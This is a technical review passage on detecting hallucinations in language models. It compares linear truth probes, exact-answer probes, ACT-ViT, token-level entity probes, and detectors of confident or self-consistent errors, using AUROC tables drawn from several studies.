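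*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show one way a network trained to predict text could learn to separate true statements from false ones. In the training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Representing whether the preceding statements are true therefore helps the network predict the next one. The toy model first memorised individual facts and only later developed a direction in its hidden states that separated true from false.

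### Two directions from the same data

A simpler way to find a direction than logistic regression is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. The two methods can give quite different results on the same data.

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. Truth shifts a state 1 to the right, and falsehood shifts it 1 to the left. The statement's topic also shifts the state, by (2, 2) for one topic and (−2, −2) for another. The true statements then lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2).

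The average is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so their difference, (2, 0), points exactly along the direction of truth. But a classifier using this direction gets half the statements wrong, because the true statement at (−1, −2) lies left of the midpoint and the false one at (1, 2) lies right of it. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which gives 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. This direction is 45 degrees away from that of truth, but it separates the statements perfectly because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels out the topic. The Fisher direction makes the same correction.

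The fitted direction is better for classifying similar data, but the difference between averages is better for changing the model's state. Adding that difference, (2, 0), to the false statement at (1, 2) gives (3, 2), the true statement on the same topic. Moving the false statement to the true side along the fitted direction gives (2, 1), which also halves the topic's contribution.

Marks and Tegmark took directions learned from statements about cities, added them to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states for false statements about Spanish words, and had the model label each statement TRUE or FALSE. The direction computed as the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements moved the model's verdict 77% of the way to its verdict on true statements, compared with 13% for the direction found by logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and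 55%.

This success doesn't extend to correcting hallucinations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) pushed the hidden states of seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along directions learned by probes, and corrected none of their false answers. Changing how a model labels a given statement seems easier than making it produce a different fact.

### Reading the answer itself

Earlier probes mostly read the hidden state at the last token of the question or of the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed the exact answer tokens, the words that decide whether a response is right. In a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the exact answer is "Hartford". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, and used a language model to locate the exact answer in each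 response.

These are the AUROCs of the instruction-tuned models on trivia, common-sense questions (WinoBias) and mathematics. The first row uses only the lowest score that the model's output layer gave to any token of the exact answer, so it needs no probe.

| What the detector reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, WinoBias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
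| Output score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probing the hidden state at the exact answer instead of the last token raises the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.18. This probe also beats the output score in every case, by a wide margin on WinoBias and a small one for Llama on TriviaQA.

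The end-of-question row shows how much of this comes from recognising hard questions. The hidden state there is the same whatever answer follows, so a probe on it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. On TriviaQA, that probe's advantage over guessing is still 74% (Mistral) and 82% (Llama) as large as the exact-answer probe's. Orgad and colleagues collected one answer per question for this test, so all of these AUROCs compare answers to different questions.

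*Detection Without Correction* found that in models above about a billion parameters, probes worked best before the first output token. The difference in performance between that position and the fifth token was significant in only two models (p = 0.012 and p = 0.038), and neither result would remain significant after correcting for tests on seven models.

### Picking a right answer that the model seldom gives

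Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe can compare answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and kept the one the probe scored highest, which improved accuracy on TriviaQA, WinoBias and Math. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, such as those where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once.

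The size of these gains depends partly on how Orgad and colleagues defined the groups. If one wrong answer makes up more than half of the samples, a majority vote is always wrong, and any rule that sometimes picks another answer will do better. When the model is mostly right, there is little room to improve. Questions on which a right and a wrong answer appeared about equally often are a fairer test, because neither answer is favored. The probe brought substantial gains on those questions too.

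Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. Their experiment shows that hidden states contain information that the frequency of the answers does not. It leaves open whether this information is about truth or about how readily the model recalls something.

They also trained probes to predict, from a single answer, what pattern the 30 samples would follow. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The low figures suggest that the hidden states of consistent errors are much like those of other answers. They don't prove that a correctness probe would miss consistent errors, because these probes predicted the type of error rather than correctness.

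### Transfer to other tasks

If probes found one general direction of truth, a probe trained on trivia should also detect mistakes in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, converting an AUROC of 0.4 to 0.6, so no probe could score below 0.5.

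They then subtracted the AUROC of the output score from the first row of the table and found that a probe moved to a new task rarely did better than the model's own output scores, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks. Probes transferred among three datasets of factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles) and among three that require common sense.

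Orgad and colleagues infer that models represent truth in several ways, each tied to a skill. But probes would also transfer poorly between datasets if each had learned quirks of its own training data, and transfer tests alone can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, anyone using a probe has to train it on the same kind of question they will use it on.

Marks and Tegmark found much better transfer. Probes trained on statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, in both the 13- and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. But all these statements were short, built from templates, and about facts the models had almost certainly learned. The models also only had to read them. Answers a model writes itself vary in many more ways.

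### Reading all layers and tokens together

The best hidden state to probe differs between models as well as tasks. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate probe for every layer at six token positions. On questions about film roles, the best probe for Mistral-7B read the first token of the answer in a middle layer. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was about 0.07 lower at the same position than at each model's best position.

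Their alternative, ACT-ViT, reads all layers and tokens at once. It treats the hidden states as an image whose rows are layers, whose columns are tokens, and whose "colours" are the coordinates of each vector. It works in three stages:

1. Shrink the image to 8 rows and 100 columns by keeping the largest values in each block.
2. Convert the vectors to a common format with a linear map, one for each language model.
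3. Pass the result through a small transformer of the kind used to classify pictures.

The common format makes it possible to train one detector on several models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used three models and five datasets, or 15 combinations. These are the AUROCs for two of the datasets, one of them in two versions:

| Model and questions | Best fixed-position probe | ACT-ViT trained on this combination | ACT-ViT trained on all 15 |
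|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.834 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.843 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.871 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.827 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA with passages | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA with passages | 0.706 | 0.700 | 0.723 |
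| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA with passages | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.783 |

ACT-ViT is better than the fixed probes in 14 of the 15 combinations, by up to 0.07. The table doesn't include a probe at the exact answer, but Orgad and colleagues measured 0.85 with one for the same Mistral model on TriviaQA and 0.83 for the same Llama model, about the same as ACT-ViT's 0.84 and 0.86. ACT-ViT's main advantage over such a probe is that it doesn't need the exact answer to be found first, which usually takes another call to a language model. ACT-ViT itself takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per answer.

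All the detectors do worst when the model answers from supplied passages. The model may have misread the passage, and hidden states may not be the best place to detect that kind of error. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that a detector based on attention weights beat probes on hidden states at finding unsupported tokens in such answers. That makes sense, since attention weights record which parts of the text the model drew on.

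ACT-ViT also seems to transfer better than ordinary probes. Bar-Shalom and colleagues left out one combination of model and dataset at a time and trained ACT-ViT on the other 14. It beat the best measure of output probability in 13 of 15 cases. For Mistral-7B on film reviews, its AUROC was 0.37 higher.

This is weaker evidence against Orgad and colleagues than it looks. When the film reviews for Mistral were left out, those for Llama and Qwen stayed in the training data, so the detector had already been trained on the task. The baselines were also easier to beat. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the best baseline had an AUROC of 0.63, while the output score that Orgad and colleagues subtracted reached 0.75 because it used only the exact answer. A stricter test would leave out a dataset for all three models.

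One drawback of the design is that the shrunken image takes 6.25 MiB per answer for a typical model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. *ActMap* (2026) reduces this to 96 KiB with a more compact map of the hidden states.

### Finding invented names in long answers

A single score is of little use for a long answer, where most statements may be right and a few wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text.

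Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, marked the entities in thousands of long answers and checked whether it could find support for them. The probe applies the logistic formula to each token, this time to predict an error, and the highest score within an entity is the entity's score. Training also partly used this maximum, because perhaps only the last digits in "born in 2002" are wrong, and it would make little sense to penalize the probe for a low score on "born".

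Obeso and colleagues tested a plain linear probe and one with an adapter in the language model's layers. The adapter improves detection but can change what the model writes, so they added a penalty during training to limit the change. The table compares both probes with the best of three measures that need no training: perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. The training data included neither HealthBench (medical questions) nor MATH (mathematical problems).

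| Questions | Llama 8B: best untrained measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapter | Llama 70B: best untrained measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
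| MATH | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, even the linear probe does far better than the best untrained measure. On trivia and mathematics, the small model's linear probe does slightly worse than the best untrained measure and beats it only with the adapter. The mathematics result resembles Orgad and colleagues' finding that a linear probe moved to a new task did no better than a measure that needs no labels.

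Linear probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. Probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 when tested on long ones. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes ready for use. At a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the best probe for the 8-billion-parameter model finds 68% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 supported and 20 invented entities, it would flag about 14 invented and 8 supported ones. When they used the probes to make models withhold doubtful answers, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

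The labels also limit these scores. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Entities counted as hallucinated if Claude found too little information about them. Some of these must be real but obscure, so a probe could score higher by recognising obscurity.

### Does a smaller model carry a weaker signal?

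A small model makes more errors, but a higher error rate alone doesn't change the AUROC. A difference in AUROC between model sizes is therefore evidence of a difference in the correctness signal, provided the questions suit both models equally.

In Obeso and colleagues' table, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters improves the linear probe's score by only 0.01 to 0.03. The untrained measures get worse, dropping from 0.938 to 0.842 on TriviaQA. So the small model's hidden states carry almost as strong a signal as the large one's, and its output probabilities carry a stronger one. This fits Liang and colleagues' expectation that confident errors become more common as models grow, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

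Obeso and colleagues also had each of five models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, read texts written by the others. Probes on larger models caught errors better in every text, and every probe caught errors better in texts by smaller models. The researchers caution that larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of the advantage of probes on those models.

Model size may affect how general the signal is more than how strong it is. In LLaMA-2-7B, Marks and Tegmark found that statements comparing two numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter model also transferred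 less well to other datasets than probes on the two larger models.

Very small models may have no usable signal. *Detection Without Correction* reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67 below 400 million parameters, but six of its seven models are larger than 410 million, so the evidence seems to come from a single model. In all six larger models, a measure of output confidence beat the probe, by 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B. This conflicts with the results of Orgad and colleagues, whose exact-answer probes beat every output measure they tried. The disagreement is a good reason to compute the output measures before training a probe.

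A model's error rate doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, but it does affect what share of the flagged and passed answers are wrong. Suppose a probe catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, the probe flags 14 wrong answers and 8 right ones, and 6 of the 78 answers it passes are wrong. If a model gets 70 wrong, as the small Qwen models did on AA-Omniscience, the probe flags 49 wrong answers and only 3 right ones, but 21 of the 48 answers it passes are wrong.

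### Labels and length as shortcuts

A probe learns to predict its labels, including their mistakes. ROUGE-L often marks correct answers wrong because they are wordy, so a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels could do well by recognising long answers. Length is easy to read from hidden states. For Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches, *The Illusion of Progress* found that the AUROC of perplexity as a hallucination detector fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 when a language model judged the answers. The paper tested only detectors that need no labelled answers, but a probe is trained on the labels and so has more opportunity to exploit their errors.

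The design of some probe studies answers part of this objection. Obeso and colleagues score entities within a long answer, all of which share that answer's length. Orgad and colleagues choose among 30 samples and judge the result by whether the chosen answer is right, so a preference for short answers would help only if short answers were right more often. Both studies also label by means other than ROUGE-L, though Orgad and colleagues used automatic rules for most datasets, and those also fail in some cases. A simple control would be to train a second probe on answer length alone and report its AUROC next to the first probe's.

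### Sensitivity to rewording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, make a more fundamental objection. They took true and false statements from four datasets and changed their form but not their content. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and flipped their true/false labels to match.

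Most transfer tests train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another. Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe on each altered version, so a low score means the method could not find a direction that separated true from false. That would be a fault of the hidden states rather than of a probe trained on different text.

For Llama-3.1-8B, true and false statements in the simplest dataset were almost perfectly separable in their original form, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. When the statements were altered, the AUROC fell as the text became less predictable to the model. The same happened across ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Small models were no less robust than large ones. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was the most robust of the ten, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least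 robust.

Negation was an exception and did not harm the retrained neural-network probes. The trouble Azaria and Mitchell's probe had with "not" therefore seems to come from its training data.

Haller and colleagues concede that some of the alterations are artificial. In further defence of probes, error detectors read answers that the model itself generated, which are predictable to it almost by definition, so any typos would have to come from the user's question. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true also worked less well as the text became stranger, so the problem isn't peculiar to probes. A model is unlikely to classify a statement correctly if the text is too garbled for it to parse.

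Translation reduced the AUROC more than the other alterations did, even though it did not make the statements noticeably less predictable. Errors by the translation software may account for some of the drop. But people ask small models questions in French and Spanish, and a probe trained and tested only in English may not work on the answers.

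## Telling confident errors from grounded answers

Many detectors rely on a model's uncertainty, so they miss errors it makes with confidence. The table shows the possible cases when someone asks a model 20 times who won the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize and then checks one of the answers.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is confident | All 20 samples name the World Food Programme | All 20 samples name the same wrong laureate |
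| The model is unsure | This sample names the World Food Programme, but most others don't | This sample names a wrong laureate, and the others name various laureates |

Repeated sampling can show whether a model answers consistently, but not whether a consistent answer is correct. If all 20 sampled answers to a question name the same wrong laureate, their semantic entropy is zero because they share one meaning, just as it would be if all 20 named the right one. Their sentence embeddings may still differ because the wording varies, but the wording of right answers varies too.

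Confidence differs slightly from consistency. A confident error is a wrong answer with a high probability, and a consistent error is one that appears in nearly every sample. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, the chance that 20 samples all give it is only 12%, compared with 82% at a probability of 0.99.

Ricco and colleagues filtered out the questions that a model gets wrong nearly every time, so their results for APORIA barely test the top right cell.

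*HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by the model's certainty and its knowledge. A model can be confidently wrong because it learned a falsehood, or because something in the prompt led it away from a fact it can otherwise recall. For questions that come without a source text, "grounded" here means that the model reliably recalls the fact.

### How often models are confidently wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied confident errors on questions that the model can answer. They kept questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then put the same questions into a new prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Alice puts test questions to a weaker student called Bob. They counted any wrong answer to the new prompt as a hallucination despite knowledge.

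They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were on the certain side of the threshold.

Some errors will always cross such a threshold unless the measure separates right from wrong perfectly, so how certain the model is of those errors matters more than whether they occur. For Mistral-7B with the child prompt, about 20% of the hallucinations exceeded the threshold, but it was a probability of only 0.5. The instruction-tuned version provides better evidence of confident errors, since about 20% of its hallucinations had a probability of 0.9 or more.

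The confident errors also recur across prompts, so they aren't just noise in the certainty measure. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that drew a confident error with either prompt did so with both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The prompts may explain some of the errors. In the Alice and Bob prompt, most students get at most three of the four questions right and Bob only needs to pass, so a plausible continuation has Bob getting something wrong. The child prompt doesn't have this problem, but it also led to confident errors.

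These percentages don't give the share of confident errors among all hallucinations, because Simhi and colleagues excluded questions that a model gets wrong when asked plainly. Learned misconceptions would show up in those questions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, did include such questions. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer, which comes from always choosing the most likely next token, and 15 randomly sampled answers. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched its meaning.

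This definition is less strict than it sounds, because the samples came from a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most likely answer. Suppose the answer depends on one token with two candidates, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, its probability rises to 0.99, and the chance that all 15 samples agree rises from 21% to 83%. Some of these errors would therefore vary a little between samples under Ricco and colleagues' settings.

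Tan and colleagues counted the errors that Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters made on trivia questions and on science questions from the SciQ dataset. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The questions that produce consistent errors may change with model size, since a larger model might learn the right answer to one question but start repeating a single wrong answer to another that a smaller model answered inconsistently.

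A detector that looks for scatter can catch more of the errors in small models than in larger ones, because more of the small models' errors are inconsistent.

### Detecting the errors that a model repeats

To compare the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model. One contained only consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, with the same number of right answers in each. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

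| Detector | SciQ, consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
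| Same probe plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Semantic entropy fails on consistent errors almost by definition. Their entropy is near zero, and entropy cannot be negative, so correct answers cannot score noticeably lower.

The probes detect consistent errors less well than inconsistent ones, but far better than chance. Across the four models in the study, the probe trained on the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. This is also evidence that hidden states contain information about more than consistency, although Tan and colleagues treat it as a failure. A probe that tracked only consistency would do no better on these errors than semantic entropy.

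It is less clear what the probes do track. They compare answers to different questions, so they may have learned which kinds of questions invite misconceptions. All the wrong answers in their training set were also consistent errors, an advantage that a probe in ordinary use lacks.

The last row adds a second model. Different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the answer, trained another probe on its hidden states, and combined the two scores:

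score = (1 − λ)·s₁ + λ·s₂

The score s₁ comes from the model that wrote the answer, and s₂ comes from the model that read it. If s₁ is 0.2, s₂ is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. λ is set to the value that works best on a validation set. The method needs a single run of the second model and no further sampling.

A separate test shows where the improvement comes from. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the probe on its own hidden states reached 0.825. The table gives the results for four second models:

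| Second model | Its probe alone | Both combined | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

When the largest Qwen model was used, the best weight for Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states was zero. The 70-billion-parameter models probably help because they can answer more of the questions correctly, and someone who can run one might ask it the question directly.

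Probes on the 3-billion-parameter models, which did not write the answers, did almost as well as the probe on the model that made the errors. So most of what that probe picked up was not specific to that model. Any model given the question and answer seems to represent much the same information, perhaps how familiar the subject is or how plausible the answer looks.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) also uses one model to read another's text, but it tries to find the exact words where a hallucination begins and ends. This is more useful than a single score when a long answer contains one wrong date.

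### Does the signal reflect truth or recall?

If hidden states help detect errors, it may be because they carry information about correctness that the output lacks. The best evidence for this comes from Orgad and colleagues, whose probe could often pick a right answer that the model seldom gave. Another explanation is that hidden states reflect whether the model recalled something about the subject. Recall and correctness usually coincide, so a probe that detects recall would appear to detect correctness on most test sets.

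*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states reflect recall of learned knowledge rather than truth. A model that has never come across a person may invent a birthplace from nothing. But a model that has read a great deal about Barack Obama may write that he was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because his name and Chicago often occur together. The paper's example of a correct statement based on the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also false, since he taught there and studied elsewhere.

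To sort the errors, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and took the greedy answer. They then ran the model again while blocking attention to the subject's name, and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution P and the new one Q:

JS = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where Mᵢ = (Pᵢ + Qᵢ)/2

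The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they don't overlap. A wrong answer with a divergence above the average for right answers counts as an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer as an unassociated one. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

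They then trained probes to separate right answers from each kind of error. The last two rows use a single number instead of a probe.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
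| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal works well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. The hidden states in layer 25 of Llama fit this pattern. Right answers and associated hallucinations both had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. Unassociated hallucinations were closer together, at about 0.5, presumably because their states contained little about the subject and mostly reflected the shared wording of the prompt.

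Ricco and colleagues found the opposite in sentence embeddings, where wrong answers scattered more than right ones. The two findings are compatible because Ricco and colleagues compared different answers to one question, while Cheang and colleagues compared answers about different people and places. If each right answer draws on facts about its own subject, right answers about different subjects should lie far apart.

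Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions it would otherwise answer with an unassociated hallucination and to keep answering those it got right. On new questions, the model refused 82% of the time when it would have given an unassociated hallucination. It refused only 28% of the time when it would have given an associated one, which was no more often than when its answer would have been right (29.5%). When the training used associated hallucinations instead, the model refused only 33% of the time in associated cases.

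The labelling method probably exaggerates the contrast, because the divergence depends on the model's confidence as well as on its use of the subject. Suppose that, with the subject blocked, a model spreads its probability evenly over 100 cities. If it had put 90% on Chicago before the blocking, the divergence is 0.50. If it had put 20% on Chicago and spread the rest evenly, the divergence is 0.06. The associated class therefore collects confident errors, which the answer's probability predictably fails to detect.

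The threshold has a related effect, because an error counts as associated only if its divergence exceeds the average for right answers, while right answers are included whatever their divergence. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention determined the labels, so they also corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token. This too affected right answers and associated errors about equally. The result supports their view that both arise in similar ways, but it doesn't remove the selection for confidence.

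Their strongest claim, that hidden states reflect recall rather than truth, also goes further than an AUROC of 0.69 supports. That score is too low for practical use but well above guessing. The probe also used hidden states from the position where the model predicts the answer, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer itself.

Both sides may be right about different errors. When Orgad and colleagues chose among 30 samples, at least one was right, so the model had some tendency to produce the right answer, and its hidden states might reflect the competition between that answer and the wrong ones. When a model has a single strong association and it is false, there may be no competing answer to detect.

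*DRIFT* (2026) provides some evidence that detectors measure recall. A version of its detector that uses only the question beat earlier detectors in most settings, although using the answer as well was more accurate. A signal present before the model answers can reflect only whether the model is likely to know the answer.

### Features that recognise a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a possible source of the recall signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

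h ≈ b + Σₖ aₖ dₖ

Here b is a constant vector, the dₖ are the directions, and most of the amounts aₖ are zero for any given state. The autoencoder learns the directions without labels, and researchers then look at which inputs make each aₖ large. Some aₖ are large for athletes or films the model can recall facts about, and others are large for those it can't.

Ferrando and colleagues found that changing these directions made the chat version of the model more or less likely to refuse a question. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, so they suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about the subject to the end of the prompt.

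Such a feature would help with an unknown athlete. It would help much less with Obama's birthplace, because the model recognises his name whether or not it recalls the right city. These errors are also more common with famous subjects. In Cheang and colleagues' data, associated hallucinations made up 14% of Llama's answers and 29% of its errors among the most popular subjects, compared with about 1% of both among the least popular.

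### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A model can also be trained to predict when it is likely to be wrong. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Most of the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each received an adapter and a linear probe on its last hidden state, and training moved the probe's output towards the probability that the original model gave to the correct option.

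They compared this output with the model's accuracy and with its consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, consistency is 0.69 whether that option is right or wrong. Accuracy is 0.9 if the option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong, so a predictor that tracks consistency can't separate the two cases.

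Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on held-out topics. For Qwen3.5-9B, its confidence predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on medical questions (0.94 versus 0.81), but more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic (0.99 versus 0.84).

The medical predictions were often wrong where a detector is most needed, on questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. The predicted accuracy for these questions was often high. No prediction fell below the 25% expected from guessing, although the model's true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

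Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training ones, while the held-out medical questions came from new fields such as ophthalmology. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but tracked consistency instead on science and medicine. The same trend appeared across individual questions, with predictions closer to consistency the further a question lay from its 100 nearest training questions in a space of text embeddings.

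The models seem to have learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question, but this didn't carry over to new topics. Their ability to track consistency did carry over, and they also learned it earlier in training.

Tracking consistency is a sensible result of this training. If a model has no usable sign of truth for a new topic, its best forecast is its average accuracy at that level of consistency, which normally rises with consistency. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned little else that generalised, though other signs of truth may have existed. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe copied the last layer's output probabilities.

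The probe made its predictions before the model answered, so it could not use the answer tokens that helped Orgad and colleagues. The models were also compressed to 4 bits and chose answers from a list without reasoning. Free-form answers may produce different internal signals.

### Two methods that claim to detect stubborn errors

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's most consistent errors may be undetectable from its internal states. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, claim to detect them by testing how well an answer withstands small disturbances. They expect a fact that the model learned from many contexts to withstand them and a memorised error not to.

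Their method, EPGS, works in four steps:

1. Take the model's near-greedy answer and find the main name in it.
2. Compute the gradient g, which records how a small change in each parameter of the last layer would affect the probability of that name.
3. Add random noise to the token embeddings of the question and compute a new gradient g′.
4. Combine the two as S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′)).

A large S suggests an error. If g has length 2 and its cosine with g′ is 0.9, S is 0.2. If noise turns the gradient further and the cosine falls to 0.4, S rises to 1.2.

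To test it on stubborn errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions where the answers largely agreed in meaning. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy (answer counts) | EigenScore | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.581 | 0.600 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.602 | 0.578 | 0.702 |
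| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
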